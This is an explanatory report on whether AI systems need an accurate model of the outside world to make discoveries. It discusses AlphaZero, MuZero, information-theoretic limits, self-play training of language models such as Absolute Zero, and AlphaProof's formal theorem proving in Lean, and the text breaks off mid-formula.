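# Whether AI needs an accurate model of the outside world to make discoveries in mathematics and physics

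## The argument and its terms

Computer programs have become stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against themselves, and researchers disagree about whether machines could make discoveries in mathematics and physics in a similar way. Much of the disagreement concerns the difference between playing a game on a computer and simulating a physical system. A program that wins at chess on a computer has won a real game, because a board stored in memory has everything chess requires. But a rocket that reaches orbit in a simulation has not flown, and the simulation leaves out whatever its programmers did not know about the fuel, metal and weather that will affect a real flight. The journalist Timothy B. Lee compares the two cases in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*.

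The debate centres on AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but no human games. It learned by self-play, generating its own experience in games against copies of itself. A scientist has no such rulebook. Some people therefore argue that discovery requires an accurate model of a world outside the system's own experience, and that self-play cannot supply one. This report calls that argument the modelling claim. It has several versions, and people who hold one often reject another.

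### Worlds, rules and models

Researchers who study learning agents describe a world as a cycle. The world is in some state, an agent acts, and the world moves to a new state. The transition rule fixes the next state from the present state and the action. At a pedestrian crossing the state is a red light with cars going past, the action is a press of the button, and the next state, some seconds later, is a green light for whoever is on foot. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the rule as

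sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ, e )

The next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the present state sₜ, the action aₜ and the environment e. A chess move is the simple case in which one outcome has probability 1. Outside games, an agent rarely sees the state itself. It gets an observation, drawn from another probability distribution that depends on the state. A doctor, for example, sees a rash and a temperature and has to infer the infection.

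A world model is anything inside a system that predicts what happens next in a world, given the world's state and an action. A driver who expects the car to slide if she brakes on ice is using one. The idea goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them first. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the term to him and says researchers still do not agree on what it means. The paper holds that a world model should provide understanding first, with prediction as a means to it, while Zhu accepts any learned representation that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The narrower predictive sense is enough here, because the modelling claim is about whether predictions come true. This report follows the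 paper in writing P* for the true transition rule and keeping it separate from the agent's internal model of that rule. The modelling claim concerns how far the internal model is from P*, and what could reduce that distance.

A simulator is a program that runs an assumed transition rule in place of the real thing, as a flight simulator does. A discovery's target world is the domain it is about. For a baker who wants to know why her loaves collapse, the target world is dough and ovens; for a number theorist, it is the natural numbers. A closed game, such as chess or noughts and crosses, is a world whose transition rule and winning condition people know completely and a computer can run exactly. In a closed game, the simulator and the target world are the same, so the chess AlphaZero learns in simulation also works on a physical board.

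### What it means to inhabit a world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), predict that future agents will "inhabit streams of experience". The word "inhabit" is ambiguous. It could mean that somebody has given the system the rules of a world, that the system can act in the world and receive true feedback, or that it is physically part of the world, made of its matter and subject to its forces.

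From here on, a system inhabits a world if it acts in that world and receives the true consequences of its actions from it. Being physically part of a world doesn't work as a test, because every computer would pass. The machine that runs AlphaZero draws current, gives off heat and would fall if dropped, but AlphaZero learns nothing about gravity from any of this. Knowing the world's rules doesn't work as a test either, because scientists are still trying to find nature's rules, so none of them would count as inhabiting nature.

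Under this definition, AlphaZero inhabits chess. A program that trains in a rocket simulator inhabits the simulator, not the sky. A program that controls a robotic arm in a laboratory and reads the instruments inhabits a small part of chemistry, where it works slowly and with measurement error. The distinction between a simulator and what it simulates is easy to miss. Silver and Sutton ask that rewards be "grounded", meaning that they arise from the environment and not from a person's opinion of the action. One of their examples is an agent that looks for a stronger material and takes its reward from a materials simulator. If the simulator models the material incorrectly, the reward gives the agent accurate information only about the simulator.

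### The claim in five steps

Written out, the modelling claim runs as follows.

1. A discovery about a target world needs a model that is accurate where the discovery lies.
2. Self-play teaches only about the world whose rule generates the play.
3. Nobody can supply nature's transition rule in a form that a computer can run.
4. So self-play cannot yield discoveries about nature.
5. This is a barrier of its own, separate from reasoning skill or computing power.

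The evidence for the first step comes from case histories, which can show what the discoverer's model got right at the time and whether that mattered. An accurate model need not be complete or explicit. As Zhu points out, a model of the atmosphere needs only the properties that matter for the weather, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can work with no explicit world model, although a good one often captures parts of the world implicitly. A chemist who screens a thousand compounds may find a drug without knowing why it works. The argument is also ambiguous about when the model must be accurate. Requiring accuracy before the discovery would rule out cases like Galileo's, since he had an accurate model of falling bodies only at the end of his work. The sensible reading is that something must correct the system's model along the way until it is accurate in the respects that matter for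 the discovery.

Silver and Sutton make much the same point with a thought experiment. An agent that had learned to reason from people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits; from people of 1,000 years ago, in terms of God; and from people of 300 years ago, in terms of Newton's mechanics. Each advance required hypotheses, experiments and revisions, and they write that an agent without such contact with the world "will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge." They are concerned about systems that imitate humans, and the modelling claim extends this concern to a system that imitates nobody and interacts only with itself.

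Researchers can get evidence about the second step by examining what a self-taught game-playing program has learned and how well it plays after someone changes the rules. The step allows that what a program learns in one world will carry over to another if the two happen to share the relevant rule.

The third step depends on how well simulators have matched measurements in each field. Isaac King, a reader of Lee's newsletter, argued the opposing view in a comment reproduced by Understanding AI: the real world also follows "a set of relatively simple deterministic rules called 'physics'", so one could simulate it and train a network on the results. This confuses knowing the rules with being able to compute their results. In protein folding, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), chemists know the rules roughly well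 enough to calculate particular cases, but there are hopelessly many possible shapes. At the edge of fundamental physics, nobody knows the rules. More computing power helps with the number of shapes, but it isn't obvious how it would help find unknown rules.

Mathematics looks like an exception, which is why steps 3 and 4 are only about nature. People wrote the axioms down, and a computer can check a formal proof against them. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) contrasts mathematics, which has fast compilers and verifiers, with natural science, which relies on physical verification that is slow, partial and itself in need of interpretation. It is less clear whether having axioms makes all of mathematics a closed game, and the answer depends on what one thinks mathematicians are discovering.

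The fourth step is an inference that goes further than the three premises support. They imply only that self-play cannot yield discoveries about nature where nobody has an accurate enough simulator. If self-play in a simulator produced one finding that a laboratory then confirmed, the unqualified version would be false. The qualified version is the simulation problem proper: a simulator can replace the target world only where it is already accurate, and finding out where that is takes data from the target world. This limit does not apply to a system that combines self-play with measurement.

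Evidence on the fifth step has to come from comparisons that hold the data fixed and vary the reasoning. If a better reasoner, or the same reasoner with a larger computer, gets much further on the same measurements, then what looked like a lack of knowledge about the world was partly a lack of skill. If extra reasoning soon stops helping and only new measurements do, the barrier looks real, though one might still call it just a shortage of evidence. This step is the most contested, and someone can accept the other four without it.

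### The hopes of 2017 and the doubts of 2018

The argument took its present shape around AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, which played only Go. In October 2017 DeepMind announced that, after three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero had won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) looked ahead to "other structured problems" and named protein folding, energy use and new materials. In Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, added drug discovery and quantum chemistry, and wondered whether a room-temperature superconductor might exist. Silver said the team had "removed the constraints of human knowledge".

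In 2017, Smithsonian magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reported a suggestion that this method could help in fields that a computer can simulate well, such as drug composition, protein folding and particle physics. The suggestion depends mostly on how good the simulation is, and few people at the time asked how one would know.

Other early doubts about AlphaGo Zero concerned its design and how widely its approach could be applied. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told reporters that it was not truly a blank slate, because human knowledge had gone into the design of the algorithm. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI versus AI* that the approach would fail on ill-structured problems such as robotics, which have no clear objective to maximise. Tim Salimans of OpenAI told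 reporters that the algorithm was not general enough to apply directly to the problems on DeepMind's list, but that it might be a first step towards them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew the opposite lesson in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). He had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI could improve abruptly, and Hanson's case relied on the slow build-up of knowledge in each field. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Yudkowsky granted that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play", but added that humans had the same closed system and still needed centuries. He wrote that his opponents could still argue that the environment contains "empirical bits" that are very hard to learn however fast the learner thinks, and he wanted that assumption written down so that people could watch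 for evidence against it. The assumption, which Yudkowsky did not believe, is close to step 5. His comparison with human players fairly shows how much fast thinking helps when the rules are known, but not how many facts a learner must get from outside when they are unknown.

The doubts had become more specific by February 2018, when Quanta Magazine collected several of them. Some have held up better than others. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, stressed that most real strategic situations involve hidden information, which chess and Go lack. Hidden information has not been much of an obstacle. Brown's poker program, Libratus, had already beaten four professionals over 20 days in January 2017, finishing $1.7 million ahead. Quanta described the video game StarCraft II as still beyond AI, but it is on Silver and Sutton's 2025 list of games where reinforcement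 learning has equalled or exceeded people.

The remark that has held up best came from Chelsea Finn, a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms. She said that all these results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world." Poker and StarCraft II are also such settings, so the later victories only added more closed games to the list. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the magazine that when reality is complex, a perfect model of an environment is hugely different from a learned estimate of one. Silver and Sutton now concede that agents of the AlphaZero type "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. However, they describe the gap largely in terms of goals, with one precise reward in simulation and many vague ones in reality, which is closer to Etzioni's complaint than to Finn's. The two complaints deserve separate treatment because a rocket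 engineer, for example, knows exactly what success would be but still lacks a perfect simulator.

### Today's camps

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's pitch, describes the goal as a machine that "derives the laws of physics from first principles" and is trained without any human data. The chipmaker NVIDIA, whose engineers are working with the company, writes of models that learn "through simulation and experience", a phrase that joins two things the modelling claim keeps strictly separate.

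The camps differ mainly over what a learner must be in contact with. Silver and Sutton's camp expects agents to outgrow human knowledge by learning from long streams of their own actions and the results. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who belongs to a world-model camp, argues in a paper that language models cannot invent new axioms but that an agent free to experiment inside a physically consistent simulation might (described in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*). An experiment camp, represented by *Embodied Science* (2026), holds that discovery is a loop through the physical world, so AI must run the instruments itself. Those who put most trust in reasoning expect a superintelligence to build far better simulators than people can, though one reader who wrote to Understanding AI with a similar view, apparently King again, agreed that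 it "will certainly still need external data". *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* takes a sceptical view and would keep AI as a collaborator, with human scientists still in charge of at least one part of the work, whether choosing the problem, running the equipment, carrying out the experiment or interpreting the results.

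## What self-play learns, and from what

The camps disagree over how far AlphaZero's success extends beyond games. The answer depends partly on what the program received from outside during training. It used the rules of the game at every move.

### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, θ. The network takes a board position s and returns p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The numbers in θ start out random, so p and v are useless at first.

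Before each move the program runs a tree search, which plays out possible continuations in memory, 800 of them during training. The search favors moves it has seldom tried, moves to which p gives a high probability, and moves that have led to positions with a high v. The fraction of times the search chose each first move becomes that move's probability in a second list, π. This list is usually better than p because the search looks ahead and the network does not. For example, a capture that wins a pawn but loses the queen two moves later may get a high probability in p and a low one in π.

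The program picks moves from π, for both sides, until the game is over. The result z is −1, 0 or +1. Training then changes θ so as to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when p equals π. The third penalises large values in θ, which reduces overfitting to chance features of particular games. Suppose there are three legal moves, with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and π = (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), and the network predicted v = 0.2 for the eventual winner. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is 1.23, and would drop to 0.80 if p equalled π. Each adjustment moves v towards the actual result and p towards the search's output π, and the improved network guides the next search.

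AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself on 5,000 specialised chips. After four hours it was playing better than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and the fully trained program lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. It also discovered all twelve openings that people play most often.

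The rules gave AlphaZero the list of legal moves, the position that follows each move, and the final result of each game. This information was always correct and took almost no computation to produce. The rest of the loop (p, v and π) consists of the program's own estimates, which improve because the program keeps correcting them against the rules. Silver and colleagues also list a few smaller aids, such as the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much randomness goes into the search. If a programmer had mistyped the rule for the knight, AlphaZero would have learned to play the mistyped game, and none of its 44 million games could have exposed the mistake. This is the second step of the modelling claim, and it holds for AlphaZero.

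### MuZero and the rules it never saw

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, looks like a counterexample, because it plans without the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules inside the search with a world model that the program learns. One function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the points scored. A third computes p and v. The hidden state need not resemble a board or a screen, because training only compares the model's predictions, up to five steps ahead, with the search's move choices and the points and results that followed.

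MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly beat it at Go, and set new records for average performance across 57 Atari games. According to the paper's abstract, it played the board games "without any knowledge of the game rules". That is true of its planning, because MuZero was not given the rule that turns a move into the next position. But the real game still ran outside the program. It turned each chosen move into the next position, returned the points and the true result, and supplied the list of legal moves at the start of each search.

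A learner doesn't need to be given the rules if it has enough contact with a world that follows them. For Atari, the full version used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to use less data used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was 731% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%, against 2,041% for the full version. Training the full version took 12 hours because software can run many copies of a video game at once, much faster than a person could play them, whereas a chemistry laboratory can't speed up its experiments this way.

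Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how far the learned model could be trusted. In Go, they let the finished program search for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it did as well as AlphaZero's search with the exact rules. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. They tentatively suggest that the Atari model was less accurate. If they are right, extra planning stops helping once the model's errors dominate, and then only more play in the real game can help.

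### What computation cannot add

Information theory sets a limit on what a learner can do without such returns from outside. Let W be some unknown fact about the world, X the data a learner has, and Y anything it computes from X, including whatever it picks up in a billion games of self-play. The data processing inequality is

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

The mutual information I(Y;W) is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about W, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If W affects Y only through X, computation can preserve or lose information that X carries about W, but it cannot add any, regardless of computing power or intelligence.

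Suppose that gravity weakens with distance r as 1/rⁿ, and that n is equally likely to be 2 or 2.1, so there is exactly one bit to learn. A programmer who doesn't know n writes a simulator, picks 2 by tossing a coin, and lets an agent train in it for a thousand years. The agent may become excellent at steering spacecraft through the simulated solar system. But the coin toss had nothing to do with real gravity, so I(X;W) = 0, and therefore I(Y;W) = 0. The agent's chance of naming the true exponent is still one half. A simulator that offered both exponents would not help, because the agent would learn to fly in both universes without learning which one is real.

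Suppose the agent can now measure the force between two bodies, double the distance and measure again. If n is 2, the force falls by a factor of 2² = 4. If n is 2.1, it falls by a factor of 2^2.1, or about 4.29. With an error of 1%, the measured factor is typically off by about 0.04, while the two predictions are 0.29 apart. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, an agent that picks the nearer prediction will be wrong about three times in 10,000, so a single comparison supplies more than 99% of the missing bit.

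Simulation can still help the agent plan the measurement, though the reading itself has to come from the world. Running both versions would show that moving the bodies 1% further apart barely distinguishes the two, because the ratios are 1.020 and 1.021, while making the distance ten times as large gives ratios of 100 and 126.

People who write simulators generally know more physics than the programmer in this example. If the programmer had chosen n = 2 because astronomers had timed the planets, X would contain the missing bit and self-play could use it, but the bit would still have come from the astronomers. The agent could not tell from inside the simulator whether the setting was based on centuries of astronomy or on a coin toss.

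### What a limited learner can gain

As a complete account of learning, though, the inequality absurdly implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing from 44 million games. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, so a learner that has the rules already has, in this sense, all the information. Kolmogorov complexity, another standard measure of information, gives the same result. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. AlphaZero's trained network takes up megabytes, but a short program containing the rules, the training procedure and a random seed would reproduce it.

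Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the measures are at fault because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would gain nothing from a list of the best chess moves, since it could work them out instantly from the rules. Any real learner has to do computation to find those moves, and it learns something by doing so.

Their own measure is epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Imagine sending somebody a dataset X in two parts: first a program Q that predicts the data, and then corrections for everything that Q failed to predict. A longer program may save on corrections. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the one that makes the total message shortest:

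|Q| + E[ log₂ 1/Q(X) ]

Here |Q| is the length of the program in bits, Q(X) is the probability it assigns to the data, and E is an average over the datasets the source might produce. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner can extract within its time limit, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the learner. A long run of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity and high entropy, while the sequence 010101… has little of either.

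Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate the program length from how the training progresses. In the simpler of their two methods, they plot the network's prediction error over time and take the area between the curve and its final level. The error stays flat on random data, falls at once on simple patterns, and falls slowly over a long period on rich patterns, so rich patterns produce a large area. The estimates are rough and typically several times higher than those from a stricter method, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

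Their cellular-automaton experiment is the most instructive for self-play. The simplest kind of cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, each cell's new state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours, so there are only 256 possible rules. The researchers ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained networks to predict the last row from the first, using datasets of 100 million tokens (the units of data a language model processes).

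Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. The pattern slides along, so the network soon predicted it perfectly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour, but flips the copy if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on. The network made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was almost zero. Under rule 54, a cell keeps its own state, but flips it if either neighbour is on. Although the rule is similar to rule 30, the network kept improving as it got more computation, and epiplexity was high.

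All these data came from random starting rows and a rule that takes eight bits to write down. Running rule 54 therefore gave the learner structure that would have taken a lot of computation to derive from the rule itself. But when the researchers gave a network enough computing power to work through the steps one at a time, this brute-force method worked best, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. The earlier structure consisted of shortcuts for a calculation that the network had lacked the computing power to do in full.

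Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games from the website Lichess in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The second is harder, because the network has to work out how a game could have reached that position. With enough computation, this format produced higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two networks were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the one that had seen the position first was clearly more accurate at judging which side stood better. The experiment shows that the order of data matters, but it does not test self-play, because the games were ordinary ones played on the site.

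Another of their experiments is closer to the gravity example. They ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, hid h of the starting cells, and had a network predict the final row one cell at a time. To do well, the network had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the final row it had already seen. It learned to do so, using computation that grew exponentially with h, but its total prediction error levelled off at h bits. Computation gave the network a way to use evidence about the hidden cells, but the h bits themselves had to come from the row.

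Epiplexity therefore answers one version of the modelling claim, that self-play in a known world teaches nothing new. A person who knows the law of gravity does not automatically know whether a particular system of three stars will hold together, and a network could learn a good deal about this by using the law to simulate such systems. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the idea to physics and likewise concludes that deterministic computation adds no information in an absolute sense but can make hidden structure explicit for a learner with limited resources.

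Epiplexity doesn't help choose between an exponent of 2 and one of 2.1. A simulator with the wrong exponent may have just as much epiplexity as one with the right exponent, and Finzi and colleagues stress that their measure doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to a given task. Limited computing power doesn't provide a way around the inequality either. If the simulator's setting is unrelated to real gravity, it isn't evidence about real gravity under any time limit.

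### Language models that set their own problems

Some researchers have tried self-play in a closed game much larger than chess, the running of computer programs. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The interpreter checks the answer by running the code.

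The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a problem that the solver gets right one time in four earns the proposer 0.75. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. To admit only programs with consistent output, they ran each one twice and rejected any whose output changed. The interpreter determined which answers were correct, as the rules of chess determined who won AlphaZero's games.

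The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a coding model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the model had practised only on code. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, averaged 48.6 across the same tests.

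The algorithm starts from a pretrained language model, despite the "Zero Data" in the paper's full title. AlphaZero began with random numbers, but this model had already trained on a vast amount of human text and code. It scored 40.2 before self-play and 50.4 after, so on the crudest count four-fifths of the final score was there at the start. The starting model also affected how much self-play added. The same procedure gave 5.7 points to a 3-billion-parameter version of the coding model and 13.2 points to a 14-billion-parameter version. Llama3.1-8B, a model from Meta, rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, and a rival method that used human-selected problems took it to 20.5. The same interpreter judged the answers in every case, so the difference must come from the starting models.

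*CompassPlay* (2026) repeats the experiment with the same 7-billion-parameter coding model on a somewhat different set of tests. To separate the effects further, it adds a version that trains only the solver. In that version, the model itself still proposes the problems.

| Training | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Solver and proposer, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
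| Solver and proposer, with the *CompassPlay* reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Most of the gain came from practice on problems that the interpreter could check. Training the model to set better problems added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics, but there was only one solver-only run, so differences this small are not reliable. The new reward did best, but it steered the proposer with 32 problems and their solutions from a standard mathematics collection, which reintroduced some outside guidance.

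Sceptics suspect that this kind of training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do by luck. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this by varying the number of attempts allowed at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The model trained by Absolute Zero's method did better than the original with few attempts but worse with many, although the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers mainly sharpens reasoning the base model can already produce.

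The 2025 paper also gives a formal argument that self-play cannot reach solutions to which the base model assigns zero probability. This rules out little, because a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to any text. AlphaZero, too, only shifted probability among moves it could have made before training, but its search gave it a better target for every move. The language model in Absolute Zero gets one reward for a whole answer, so it has to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one. If correct answers are rare enough, it will never produce one in practice.

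According to *R-Diverse* (2026), self-play with language models often collapses after early gains, partly because the proposer writes problems that look different but exercise the same skills. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a study in which collapse was the normal outcome unless training both controlled which problems entered the training set and tied the reward to something outside the model. R-Zero, one of the systems in the survey, checks its problems by agreement among the solver's own answers, so it can reward a mistake that those answers share. This can't happen in chess self-play, because the rules determine who won regardless of whether the programs agree.

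Other successors keep an external checker but change the self-play environment. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the checker is an optimisation solver, a program that finds the best solution under stated limits, such as the cheapest delivery plan. The full system scored 90.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 87.1 when the proposer no longer had to write code for its own problems. The solver can establish that a plan is the cheapest within the stated limits, but it cannot check whether those limits describe any real warehouse.

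*Explorer-Zero* (2026) places a 4-billion-parameter pretrained model in software environments that it can reset and retry. When the model interacted with the environment to create problems, instead of writing them in one go, scores rose on all four measures in the comparison, in one case from 4.8 to 24.7. Even in a world made entirely of software, it seems to help if the model learns how that world behaves before setting itself problems.

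None of these judges can supply a fact about gravity. Python runs a program that divides by r^2.1 without error, just as it runs one that divides by r². A pretrained model would still very probably give the exponent as 2, because its training text includes the work of people who measured it. That text is part of X in the inequality, and self-play may make the physics in it easier to use.

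## Whether mathematics is a closed game

If any science is a closed game like chess, it should be mathematics. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers without measuring anything, whereas physicists had to measure gravity. He started from a handful of assumptions, and a computer can now check the proof line by line.

### Proof as a game for one player

The game runs on Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that computer code is correct. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Mathematicians have built Mathlib, a shared Lean library of definitions and theorems that later proofs can use.

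A position in the game is a list of goals still to prove, each with the assumptions available for it. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the list. For example, to prove "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true", the first move takes "P and Q" as an assumption and leaves "Q and P" as the goal. The second move splits that goal into two, Q and P, each of which follows directly from the assumption. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the assembled proof, and the player wins if the kernel accepts it.

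Formal theorem proving fits the definition of a closed game. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compare it to "a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment". Chelsea Finn had pointed to the same condition to explain the victories of 2017. Theorem proving has no opponent, so it isn't self-play in the strict sense, but a program can learn from it in much the same way.

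Proof differs from chess in two ways. Every chess game starts from the same position, and all other positions arise in play, but somebody has to supply the statement that a proof starts from. A proof also has infinitely many possible moves, because a tactic can contain any formula. For example, one way to prove that some prime is larger than n starts by naming the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, a number that does not appear in the statement being proved.

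### How AlphaProof learned to play

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, combines a neural network of 3 billion parameters with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's. The network takes the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search then tries the tactics in Lean. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better. When a goal splits into several, only the longest branch counts. Splitting eight steps into branches of three and five therefore scores −5, while splitting them into two branches of four scores −4. This scoring favours dividing a problem into parts of equal difficulty. Because every part needs a proof, the search works mostly on the unproven part that looks hardest.

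The rules of chess specify the starting position, but the AlphaProof team had to produce its own, in the form of problems stated in Lean. People had written far too few of these, so the team trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language. The training began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. The model then turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each problem. Translation took roughly 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof's main training took.

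AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. The training program favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts, much as Absolute Zero rewarded problems of moderate difficulty. Successful proofs and disproofs became training data, and the improved network guided the next round of searches.

For the hardest problems, the team added a second stage of learning. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of a single target problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on these variants and the target until it found a proof or ran out of time.

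| Average computation per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | International Olympiad, without geometry | Undergraduate competition (Putnam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The best of the other systems compared solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. From the first row to the last, computation increased 360,000-fold and AlphaProof's Putnam score doubled. Its success also depended heavily on the subject. With the most computation, it solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

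At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs and gave each full points.

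People and a language model did some of the work around the proofs. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and their first day of attempts at one combinatorics problem failed. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions..."), Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth.

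AlphaProof therefore does not test what a program can learn from axioms alone. Before its main training, its network, unlike AlphaZero's, trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical writing, and then on 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib. A tenth of the data in the main training also came from Mathlib. AlphaProof's own experience clearly added a lot, because its scores on problems outside the training set kept rising throughout the main training. But these results do not show how far it would have got without the human mathematics.

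### Programs that choose their own theorems

A program that could invent worthwhile statements would no longer need people to supply a million problems. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura et al., 2025) gave language models 40 files from Mathlib and had them write new statements in Lean. Of the 12,289 statements they wrote, 3,776 (31%) were well formed and non-trivial, where "non-trivial" meant that aesop, one of Lean's automatic tactics, could not prove them. Training a prover on conjectures from one area of mathematics improved its work in that area. The system also verified several theorems in topology about semi-open and pre-open sets, which are variations on ordinary open sets.

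*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model states conjectures and then tries to prove them. The model learns proof strategies from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The loop rediscovered a research-level theorem, which is good evidence that such a system can get beyond textbook exercises. It is weaker evidence that the system can judge which new theorems are worth proving, because mathematicians had already decided that this one was.

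More recent work tries to put the method on a theoretical footing. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats theorems as points in a network and joins two of them, x and y, if

|succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ ε for every prover f in some class

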